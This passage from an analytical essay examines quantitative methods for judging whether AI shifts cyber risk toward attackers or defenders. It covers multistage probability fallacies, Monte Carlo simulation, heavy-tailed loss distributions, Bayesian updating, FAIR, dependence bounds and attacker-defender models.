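| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

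Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares suspected that the format had produced this answer. Someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" will choose probabilities near 50%, so *n* steps will give roughly 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, with Carlsmith's figure in between. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so the effect lowered it by eight percentage points even though he was watching for it.

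Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He called his product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also gave a version with three premises, which again came to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, since he knew the earlier answer and was trying to be consistent. He didn't claim much for it himself.

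His better defense is that some events require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Compressing such a claim into one or two premises hides how unlikely it is. He argues that if a common cause would make several premises true together, the forecaster should make that cause a premise. For Trump's nomination, a forecaster could estimate how likely Trump was to be an unusually effective campaigner, while also allowing for the chance that he would win without being one.

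In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no reason in his note, so it is not a concession to Soares. The range he published with his original estimate is more informative. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. But a range doesn't remove the bias Soares suspected, because if a forecaster's guess at every step is too low, distributions centered on those guesses will be too low as well.

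Soares also pointed out that the answer depends on which outcome is treated as requiring a chain of conditions. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares instead treated survival as requiring at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives humanity only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, which is the same objection that critics make to chains leading to catastrophe.

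Arguments about cyberattacks can also multiply either the attacker's chances of success or the defender's. An attacker who must complete ten steps, with a 90% chance at each, fails about two times in three. A defender who must hold ten independent entry points, with a 90% chance of holding each, fails just as often. Someone who prefers one conclusion can therefore usually find a true description of the problem that leads to it.

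*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite trick of listing many alternative ways for an event to happen. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Lowering each route's chance to 5% reduces the total to 40%. A useful check on both errors is to estimate the attacker's chance of success from one chain and the defender's from another. If the two don't add up to about 100%, at least one chain is wrong.

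### When a point estimate is good enough

A point estimate is good enough if no plausible error in it would change the decision. This can happen when the uncertainty in each input is small. In the five-factor example, the analyst could be 95% sure that AI had increased harm if the 90% interval for each factor extended only 18% either side of the best guess, instead of a factor of two. Few numbers in this field are that precise.

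A single best estimate can also be enough when it is far from the threshold that matters. With the original half-to-twice intervals, any best estimate above 4.7 leaves less than a 5% chance that harm has fallen. If attack volume had risen tenfold instead of doubling, the best estimate would be 7.2, and the analyst could conclude without a simulation that AI favored offense.

The threshold depends on the decision and need not be 1. Suppose a hospital group would lose $1 million a year to cyberattacks without AI, and AI multiplies that loss by the five-factor result. A safeguard that prevents 10% of the group's losses and costs $10,000 a year is worth buying unless the result is below 0.1, which has a probability of about 0.2%, so the group can rely on the point estimate. But the point estimate would mislead the group if the safeguard cost $150,000 a year. At 1.44, the safeguard would save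 $144,000 a year, slightly less than it costs, so the group would reject it. The expected saving depends on the mean of about 2.2 and is more than $220,000 a year, which makes the safeguard worth buying.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives similar advice about health risks from pollution in its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997). According to the EPA, a simulation may be unnecessary when the remedy is cheap, or when a simple calculation known to overestimate exposure shows a risk clearly below the level of concern. It may be worthwhile when the risk is marginal and the remedy is expensive. The agency suggests starting with a simple model and adding complexity only if that would improve the decision.

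The overestimate is deliberate. In the five-factor example, the five most pessimistic values gave a 46-fold increase in harm. If a country could tolerate that, its analysts could stop there. Otherwise, they would have learned very little, because the chance of an increase that large is only about 1 in 8,000.

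## Replacing single numbers with probability distributions

In the five-factor example, a short formula gave the spread of the result because every factor was lognormal and independent of the others. Few real models meet both conditions. Most mix probabilities, multipliers and sums of money, and analysts usually handle them with Monte Carlo simulation, which Sandberg and colleagues applied to the Fermi paradox.

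### How a simulation works

The analyst writes the model as an equation, states the claim in terms of the equation's result, and gives each factor a distribution. In the five-factor example, "AI favors offense" means that harm with AI, divided by harm without it, is above 1. A computer then draws one value for each factor from its distribution. Suppose it draws 2.9 for attack volume, 1.1 for success, 0.8 for harm, 1.3 for detection and 1.9 for patching. The result is (2.9 × 1.1 × 0.8) ÷ (1.3 × 1.9) = 1.03, a slight rise in harm. The next draw might give 0.6, a fall in harm.

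After 10,000 draws the analyst sorts the results. The middle one is the median, the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of the 90% interval, and the share above 1 is the probability of the claim. With the original half-to-twice intervals, about 6,500 results are above 1, which agrees with the formula's 65%. More draws reduce the sampling error in this share, which could easily be nine percentage points with 100 draws and about one point with 10,000, but they don't show whether half-to-twice was the right range.

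### Choosing a distribution for each factor

| Quantity | Usual distribution | Why it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability, such as the chance that an attempt succeeds | Beta | Stays between 0 and 1, and is easy to update with counts | Treats cases as independent when updated |
| A multiplier, such as growth in attempts | Lognormal | Never negative; doubling is as likely as halving if the median is 1 | A wide range produces a very large mean |
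| An expert's minimum, most likely value and maximum | PERT | Needs only three judgments | Allows nothing beyond the maximum |
| The loss from one incident | Heavy-tailed, such as a power law | Keeps extreme losses fairly probable | The mean may depend on an assumed upper limit |

PERT takes its name from the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, a method of planning projects. If *a* is the minimum, *m* the most likely value and *b* the maximum, the mean of the distribution is

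(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

Such three-point judgments are common well outside computer security. *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost-estimating guide, gives an example in which errors in sizing a drone's software multiply its cost by a minimum of 0.76, a most likely value of 1.00 and a maximum of 1.40.

Suppose an expert thinks that AI multiplies some factor by at least 1, most likely 2 and at most 10. The mean is (1 + 8 + 10) ÷ 6 = 3.17. For four independent factors of this kind, multiplying the most likely values gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the mean of the product is 3.17⁴, or about 101. The median is about 66, and the 90% interval runs from roughly 14 to 300. The product exceeds 16 more than nine times in ten.

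The bias arises because the range is lopsided. Each factor has about a 75% chance of being above its most likely value, so the most likely value is usually too low, and multiplying four of them compounds the error. In the five-factor example the best guesses were medians, so their product was the median of the result. Anyone who collects best guesses therefore has to find out whether people mean the most likely value or the median.

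### Where the ranges mislead

In the example above, PERT gives values over 10 no probability, and values between 9 and 10 only about 1 chance in 10,000. If an expert offered 10 as a bad but realistic case, the simulation would practically rule it out. One remedy is to treat the expert's low and high values as percentiles and fit the distribution's true minimum and maximum to them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, although they concede that their method probably underestimates risks with fat tails.

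Simulations with bounded inputs can produce thin tails. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) simulated the yearly cyber losses of MGM Resorts, a casino company that hackers attacked in 2023, using 10,000 draws from PERT distributions, which have a fixed minimum and maximum. The mean loss was $92.6 million and the 95th percentile was $122 million, only about a third higher. Recorded losses vary far more. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports a median loss per incident of $2.2 million and a 95th percentile of $266 million, 121 times as much, among companies with yearly revenue above $10 billion. Some of that spread comes from differences between companies and incidents, which a model fitted to one known attack leaves out, but a forecast of next year's losses has to include incidents that have not happened yet.

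Widening the range causes a different problem, because it can raise the mean without any new evidence about AI. If the expert raises each factor's maximum from 10 to 20 out of caution, the mean of each factor rises from 3.17 to 4.83, and the mean product of four factors rises from 101 to 546.

Lognormal factors behave similarly. Suppose the analyst in the five-factor example is less certain and widens each interval from half-to-twice to a quarter-to-four-times. The median stays at 1.44, but the mean rises from 2.2 to 8.5, while the probability that harm has increased falls from 65% to 58%. The analyst could truthfully report that expected harm is now almost four times the earlier estimate, or that the case for offense has weakened. The higher mean is legitimate because a small chance of an enormous increase in harm matters to anyone who would suffer it. But it comes almost entirely from the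 far upper end of the ranges, where evidence is scarcest. A careful analyst will show results for several interval widths and report the median and the probability that harm has increased alongside the mean.

Running a simulation neither corrects nor exposes errors in the equation itself. The factor of 1.5 for success was supposed to describe attacks on unchanged defenses. If the people who supplied it were thinking of today's companies, which already patch faster, then dividing by 1.3 for patching counts the same improvement twice. Without that division, the median is 1.88 and the probability that harm has risen is 77%.

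### Heavy-tailed losses

The choice of distribution matters most for the size of losses, because a few incidents account for much of the total. The 103 largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019 came to $18 billion, according to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), and the 2017 NotPetya malware campaign caused nearly a fifth of that.

Many analysts use a lognormal distribution for losses, which allows for some very large ones. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses one but warns that it understates the extreme tail, and recent insurance data support that warning. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 American claims that led to a recorded loss. Half of the losses exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000, and 2.5% exceeded $5 million. A lognormal distribution that matched the first two thresholds would put the third at only $3.3 million.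 The real tail is probably even heavier than the data show, because policy limits cap some of the recorded losses.

Verizon withholds the average, saying only that it has seven figures, which means that more than nine claims in ten cost less than the average. Published averages also depend on which incidents researchers include. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives $4.99 million per breach, but its sample left out breaches of fewer than 2,590 or more than 115,380 records. Cyentia's mean is $14 million, based on publicly reported losses with no such upper limit.

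A quantity that follows a power law can have an infinite mean. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examined 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 records, the probability that a breach involved at least *V* records was proportional to 1/*V*^0.7. Breaches at least ten times as large were therefore about one-fifth as common. If we sort breaches into bands, each covering sizes ten times those of the band below, each band contributes about twice as many records as the one before. The total grows without limit as bands are added, so the mean is infinite unless something limits the size of a breach.

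This makes the effect of AI harder to measure. Even if the number of breaches per year and the distribution of their severity stayed the same, ten years of data would typically contain about 27 times as many stolen records as one year, because a longer period is more likely to include a giant breach. The average loss per breach therefore rises as the database grows, and an analyst could easily attribute to AI a rise caused by heavy tails.

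Later studies that measured losses in money rather than records reached similar conclusions. A distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that estimate exponents between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found infinite-mean behavior in most business sectors. But no dataset can prove that a mean is infinite, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges, and a company's losses can't exceed the amount of money that exists. Analysts therefore often cap the distribution at some maximum loss.

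But the estimated mean then depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose every loss is at least $1 million and larger losses follow a power law with exponent 0.7. If the analyst counts every loss above $1 billion as $1 billion, the mean loss is $24 million. If the cutoff is $10 billion, the mean is about $50 million. The probability of losing more than $100 million is 4% in both cases. Expected annual loss is closest to what defenders care about, but the chance of exceeding a stated loss is often safer to estimate. Risk analysts plot this chance for every possible loss on a loss exceedance curve.

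Even that becomes unreliable beyond the largest event on record. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 incidents that each hit several organizations. They measured size by the number of victims. A power law with an exponent of 0.74 was a plausible fit, but a lognormal fitted about as well. They used the power law to estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, costing about $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average, and concluded that insurers could bear it.

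The 206-year figure is weak support for that conclusion. It is an average over 10,000 resamplings of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also makes disasters look rarer than averaging their yearly probabilities would. If half the resamplings gave 20 years and half gave 392, the average wait would be 206 years, but the average yearly probability would be about 1 in 38.

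### Updating a distribution with data

Bayesian updating combines a distribution based on judgment with observations, and for a beta distribution the calculation takes one line. An analyst can read Beta(2, 18) as equivalent to watching 20 companies for a year and seeing 2 of them suffer an incident. Its mean is 2 ÷ 20 = 10%, close to Cyentia's estimate that a typical firm has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident in a year. Its 90% interval runs from about 2% to 23%.

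Now suppose that a new attack tool appears, and that 8 of 40 similar companies have an incident in the following year. The analyst adds the 8 to the first number and the 32 without incidents to the second:

Beta(2 + 8, 18 + 32) = Beta(10, 50).

The new mean is 10 ÷ 60 = 16.7%, which is closer to the observed 20% than to the original 10% because the observations have twice the weight of the original estimate. The interval narrows to about 9.5% to 25%, and the probability that the true rate is above 10% rises from 42% to 93%.

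The calculation treats the 40 companies as separate pieces of evidence. If all 8 incidents came through one supplier, they are closer to a single observation and should move the estimate much less. The update also does not show that the new tool caused the increase.

Data of this kind help most with common events. If a catastrophe happens once every 50 years on average, there is an 82% chance that a given decade will have none. If it happens once every 200 years, the chance is 95%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for one rate over the other, even though they differ by a factor of four.

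### How companies already do this

The best-known method of this kind in computer security is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the risk specialist Jack Jones designed. The analyst starts with a specific scenario, such as criminals encrypting a hospital's records, and estimates how often attackers will try it in a year and how likely an attempt is to cause a loss. Together these give the frequency of losses. The analyst then estimates how large each loss will be. Each estimate is a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges.

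The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes FAIR as a standard. Analysts using an earlier version had to state their confidence in the most likely value. The Open Group has since replaced that setting with a choice of distribution, so that the assumption about shape is visible. Analysts may still report the result as one number, such as the average, according to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020). Doing so discards most of the information the simulation was meant to provide.

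Hubbard and Seiersen (2016), in *How to measure anything in cybersecurity risk*, brought similar techniques to a wider audience. They wanted to replace the usual high, medium and low ratings with numerical ranges, simulation, Bayesian updating and loss exceedance curves. Such ratings are easy to criticize, and a reviewer in IEEE Cipher (*Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*) recalled the "sometimes arcane rituals" people use to multiply a medium frequency by a low impact.

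Critics have objected to FAIR's inputs from early on. The security blog TaoSecurity called them arbitrary. A commenter on its post *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) replied that FAIR helps to draw out what experts know, but conceded that bad inputs still give bad outputs. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, warned that financial models of cyber risk can give an "overly rosy view of risk", depending on their data. RiskLens' *Cyber Risk Quantification Too “Rosy”?* (2023) responds to the warning, but the MGM simulation suggests that he was right, at least about thin tails. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) objects that FAIR counts only financial losses, so it counts a patient's cancelled operation only as lost revenue or a legal claim.

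Some of the strongest warnings come from FAIR's own supporters. The FAIR Institute's *The Risk of Mis-Quantifying Risk* quotes Jones as saying that automated tools with inaccurate results can do more harm than good. The underlying problem is that people rarely check how their estimates turned out. A review of Hubbard and Seiersen's book in INFORMS Analytics (2016) notes that many decision-makers choose methods that make them feel more confident without improving their performance, and then don't measure how good their forecasts are. Hubbard and Seiersen direct this criticism at ratings, but it also applies to a company that never checks its simulations against outcomes.

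### The charge of false precision

Many people distrust all such numbers because a percentage sign makes a guess look like a measurement. Detractors quoted in *Modelling cyber risk* call FAIR's results guesswork. Jones responds in *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says* that users should "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. If a loss turns out to be $30 million, an interval of $1 million to $50 million is accurate despite being imprecise, whereas a precise estimate of $4.2 million is wrong. Cyentia Institute calculates that a single-figure estimate of a breach's cost based on the number of records has about a 37% chance of being off by a factor of ten or more.

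Readers can also check a stated range against outcomes. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to refute, whereas a predicted tenfold increase that never shows up in yearly figures is a reason to re-examine the model. Over many estimates, readers can score 90% intervals much like probability forecasts, by counting how many contain the true value.

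The reply is persuasive for quantities that somebody will eventually observe, such as the number of incidents next year or the cost of a breach. It is weaker for the figure at the center of the debate, because nobody will ever observe this year's harm in a world without AI. We can therefore check some of the estimates that went into the 65% in the five-factor example, but not the 65% itself. The evidence for such a figure supports nothing more precise than "about two chances in three, if these ranges are right."

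## Dependence between steps, and responses by attackers and defenders

The calculations so far treated the five factors as independent, but one AI capability usually affects several of them. A model that reads code well helps attackers find more flaws and turn more of them into working attacks, so it raises both the number of attempts and their success rate. It also helps defenders write patches. If the analyst has underestimated the model, several of the five guesses will be wrong for the same reason, and their errors will not cancel in the way the earlier interval of 0.31 to 6.8 requires.

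### How correlation changes the five-factor result

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always together). When a model multiplies and divides lognormal factors, the variance of the result's logarithm is

Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ sᵢ sⱼ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ,

where the second sum covers every pair of factors. Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of factor *i*'s logarithm, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between two logarithms, and sᵢ is +1 if the model multiplies by the factor and −1 if it divides by it. Two attacker factors that rise together therefore widen the result. An attacker factor and a defender factor that rise together narrow it.

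Each factor in the example has a variance of 0.178. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between any two of the attackers' factors (volume, success and harm) and between the defenders' two factors, and zero between attackers' and defenders' factors. Four pairs are then correlated, so the total variance is 0.178 × (5 + 2 × 4 × 0.5) = 1.60. If the correlation between the sides is also 0.5, the contributions of the six pairs between them are subtracted, and the total variance falls to 0.178 × (5 + 4 − 6) = 0.53.

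| Correlation | 90% interval | Mean | Chance of a result below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 to 6.8 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 0.5 within each side, none across | 0.18 to 11.5 | 3.2 | 39% |
| 0.5 among all five | 0.43 to 4.8 | 1.9 | 31% |
| 0.5 within each side, −0.5 across | 0.10 to 21 | 5.5 | 41% |

The median is 1.44 in every row. Correlation among all five is plausible if both sides use the same models, because a surprisingly strong model would then help both. The last row represents a case in which attacks overwhelm the people who investigate alarms and install patches, so defense gets worse as attacks increase. Nobody has measured these correlations. They hardly affect the odds that AI favors offense, but the mean harm is almost three times as high in the last row as in the third.

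### A three-step chain

Conditional probabilities are easier to use than correlations when each step either succeeds or fails. Suppose an extortionist has to get into a company's network, reach its backups, and finish before anyone responds. Suppose also that 30% of attackers have a capable AI agent.

| Step | With the agent | Without it | Average over all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 60% | 20% | 32% |
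| Reach the backups | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| Finish before anyone responds | 80% | 40% | 52% |

Multiplying the averages gives a 7.0% chance of completing all three steps. The correct figure is 11.8%, because attackers who complete one step are more likely than attackers overall to have the agent, which improves their chances at the next. Among those who get in, 56% have the agent, and the group's average chance of reaching the backups is 52.5%. Among those who reach the backups, 75% have the agent, and the average chance of finishing is 70%. The chance of completing all three steps is therefore 0.32 × 0.525 × 0.70 = 11.8%.

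A Bayesian network is a diagram of such a calculation, with a node for each variable, an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a table of conditional probabilities at each node. This one has an arrow from "the attacker has the agent" to each of the three steps, and it requires 7 probabilities. Without the diagram's assumptions, describing four yes-or-no variables would take 15. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. For example, a company that finds an intruder in its backups can raise its probability that the attacker has the agent from 30% to 75%.

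Every missing arrow is an assumption of independence, and it is easy to leave out an arrow that should be there. For example, if an understaffed security team makes both the second and third steps easier, the network above still gives too low an answer.

### When the dependence is unknown

Even an analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can put limits on the answer. If two events have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both happen must satisfy

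max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

These are the Fréchet bounds. For a longer chain, the upper bound is the probability of the least likely step. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, or zero if that is negative.

The earlier chain of ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, had a 60% chance of succeeding if the steps were independent. Without any assumption about how the steps depend on one another, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If each step has a 90% chance, the range is 0% to 90%. For the extortionist it is 0% to 32%, but the analyst can narrow it by assuming only that whatever helps with one step never hurts with another. Independence then gives the lowest possible answer, so the range becomes 7% to 32%. The upper bound can be enough for a decision. If good evidence shows that one step succeeds no more than 2% of the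 time, the whole chain can't succeed more often than that, however the steps depend on one another.

Probability bounds analysis, which the risk analyst Scott Ferson and his colleagues developed, extends this idea from single events to whole distributions. The analyst draws a lower and an upper bound on the curve that shows the probability that a quantity is below each possible value. The true curve must lie between these bounds, which together are called a probability box.

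If the five-factor example keeps its half-to-twice ranges but assumes nothing about dependence, the chance that harm has fallen could be anywhere from 0% to about 91%. The chance would be 0% if the errors always offset one another exactly, because the result would then be 1.44 every time. Trying several correlations in a simulation would not show the full range, because factors can depend on each other in ways that one coefficient misses, such as moving separately in ordinary years and together in the worst ones. The range is too wide to help in choosing a policy, but it shows that the earlier figure of 35% was precise largely because of an assumption about dependence that nobody had checked.

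### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The arguments so far give attacks fixed probabilities, as if they were storms. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed terrorism in much the same way, by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that this product ignores correlations among its parts and can't show how best to divide a defense budget. He also objected to assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents without modeling how they pursue their goals.

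Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability can rank risks in the wrong order when the two are correlated. In a hypothetical example, site A's defenses are down half the time. An attack succeeds with 90% probability when they are down and 10% when they are up, so the average vulnerability is 50%. Attackers strike whenever, and only when, the defenses are down, so the threat is also 50%. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but the true probability of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Site B has the same threat and a constant vulnerability of 60%, which gives 30%. If the consequences are equal, the formula ranks B as the greater risk, although site A's risk is higher.

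Past success rates can be just as misleading. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. The overall rate was higher for A because elite attackers had made most of the attempts at A, and ordinary attackers nearly all the attempts at B. Both groups did better with B, where elite attackers succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 50% for A, and ordinary attackers 10%, compared with 5%. If defenders respond to the overall rates by strengthening defenses against A, and this pushes both groups toward B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

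Attackers can also investigate before they choose a plan. Brown and Cox describe a defender who believes that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from a successful attack from 1 million to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. An attacker with no further information picks B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, light protection against both plans is better. It saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B. In computer security, automated probing makes this kind of research easier.

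Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose defense of the formula prompted these examples, had argued that all probabilities depend on current knowledge, whether for terrorism or engineering failures. Ezell added in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) quote the letter in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* and reply that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

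Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. Their preferred models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, also need estimates of what attackers want and know. Ezell's approach is easier to justify for common cybercrime than for terrorism, because frequent attacks leave records that already include some adaptation. Even those records are little help in predicting what criminals will do after a large change in their tools or in the defenses.

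### How each side responds

An attacker's simplest response to a stronger defense is to take another route. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of getting into a company by one route and a 10% chance by another, and AI-assisted patching cuts the first chance to 4%. A model that assumes the intruder sticks with the first route predicts that the success rate will fall to 4%, but the intruder switches to the second route, so it falls only to 10%.

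Attackers can also switch victims. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) argues that some of a company's defense spending merely redirects attackers to others, so the company benefits more than society does. This is an economic argument, not a result of his formal model, but it is still a good reason not to assume that break-ins have fallen as much across a whole country as they have at well-defended companies.

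His formal model deals with the number of places an attacker can enter, N. It compares how much a small amount of attacker AI raises the chance of a breach with how much the same amount of defender AI lowers it. Let *r* be this ratio when there is one entry point. If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for analyzing warning signs among all N, the ratio before either side has invested is

*r*N ÷ (1 + γ(N − 1)).

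Here γ runs from 0, when warnings at one entry point don't help at the others, to 1, when they help fully. With *r* = 0.2 and ten entry points, the ratio is 2 without sharing, 0.36 with γ at 0.5, and 0.2 with full sharing. Sharing information can therefore move the advantage from attackers to defenders even if the defenders' AI doesn't improve. But Bono gives no measured value for *r* or γ, and his units of AI are not dollars.

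Cheaper attacks also bring in more attackers. In the earlier example of a region's companies, an attempt cost $2,000 and succeeded 1% of the time before AI, so criminals broke even if a successful breach brought in $200,000. After AI, attempts cost $500 and succeeded 2% of the time, so the break-even point fell to $25,000 and every victim worth between $25,000 and $200,000 to them became profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts this for the many unusual systems that attackers previously ignored because each took too much manual work. If defenders brought the success rate back to 1%, the break-even point would rise to $50,000 and some of the new attacks would stop. Attack volume therefore depends partly on the other factors, and an analyst who estimates it separately will understate what defense achieves.

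Ignoring how attackers respond to a policy can reverse the ranking of two policies. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, built an artificial game in which defenders can't patch everything and attackers choose which exploits are worth developing. One rule first patches flaws that attackers are known to be using, and the other patches in order of a published score. When exploits had a middling development cost and the attackers' plans stayed fixed, patching known targets first looked better by 3.0% of the usual loss. Once attackers could respond to each rule, patching by score was better by 4.7%. At a lower and a higher cost, the two methods agreed on which rule was better. The costs are invented, so the game shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

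Defenders respond too, often after the damage is done. The US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities lists a flaw only after someone has observed its use in an attack. A rough way to include this in the five-factor example is to assume that for every 1% rise in harm, defenders eventually take measures that cut harm by 1%. If H is the final result, H = 1.44 ÷ H, so H = √1.44 = 1.2. The 90% interval narrows to about 0.55 to 2.6. The chance that harm has fallen stays at 35%, because this response makes a change in harm smaller without reversing it. Harm is still 44% higher until defenders respond, and the 1.2 doesn't include the extra defense spending.

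### Searching everything or choosing a part

Traditional security software is cheap to run on every machine, but the most capable AI models work better the longer they run, and each hour costs money. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) argues that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across all their systems, while attackers can afford to run it on the part they choose to attack.

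A small formula makes the argument easier to test. Suppose a company's systems have M equally large parts. The defender spends D on searching all of them for flaws, and an attacker spends A on searching *k* of them with the same model. The attacker searches each chosen part more thoroughly if

A ÷ *k* > D ÷ M, or equivalently A ÷ D > *k* ÷ M.

If the attacker picks 10 parts out of 1,000, just over 1% of the defender's budget is enough.

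This matters only if more thorough searches keep finding more flaws. If $100 of searching finds every usable flaw in a part, a defender with $100,000 can cover all 1,000 parts, and an attacker gains nothing by spending more than $100 on any of them. Withers expects more powerful tools to keep finding flaws, because complex software has a practically inexhaustible supply of them. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year, which helps defenders match what attackers could do earlier, but the best models remain expensive.

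The formula also assumes that each defender pays alone. If 200 companies use the same software and share the cost of one search, the attacker needs more than twice a single company's budget instead of 1% of it. Software makers can run such a search for all their customers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. After a full search, a defender may need to check only new code. If 50 of the 1,000 parts change and the attacker looks for flaws in 10 of those, the threshold rises from 1% to 20%, at least until a better model makes it worth searching the old code again.

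The CNAS argument is therefore strongest when a well-funded attacker targets an organization with a lot of software that nobody else uses. Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far and presents the reversal as a possibility.

A simpler rule became popular after Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview's results improved with more spending. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) proposed that to secure a system, defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. Willison (2026) helped to circulate the rule. It is the special case *k* = M of the formula above, in which the attacker also searches everything. A defender needs to spend more than the rule implies if attackers can concentrate on a few parts, but less if it shares the cost with others.

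### Models of discovery and repair

Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that AI makes flaws easier for defenders to find but doesn't equally increase their capacity to check reports and release fixes, especially among volunteers who maintain open-source software. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose repair queue overloads, making staff worse at deciding what to fix first, so faster discovery alone doesn't protect the company.

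Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, give an exact condition for when defenders keep up. In their main model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at rate λ, and uses the flaw and leaves at rate θ. Defenders discover flaws at rate δ and can patch them at rate μ, while new flaws appear at rate γ (unrelated to Bono's γ). The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

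λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ.

The average harm per flaw is finite only if attackers gather more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than spare patching capacity allows. Otherwise, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite, even though most flaws do little harm.

In a numerical example by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers gather at a net rate of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and spare patching capacity is 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. Each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. AI then doubles the rates at which new attackers are attracted, defenders discover flaws, and defenders patch them. Attackers now gather at a net rate of 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, faster than the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. Cosandal and colleagues conclude that equal improvements on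 both sides need not preserve security.

The paper's conclusion depends on which rates AI changes. The paper holds θ fixed, so doubling λ more than triples the net rate at which attackers gather. If AI also doubles θ, because attackers finish with each flaw sooner, the same formula gives about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than before AI. If it doubles γ as well, because developers write flawed code twice as fast, everything happens twice as fast and the result is again 34. The model shows which rates to measure, but it can't yet determine which side gains.

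In other models, the attacker and defender choose their strategies. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes a defender who can invest in finding failures early and in repairing them after incidents, knowing that an attacker will then decide how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender does best by funding both, only one, or neither.

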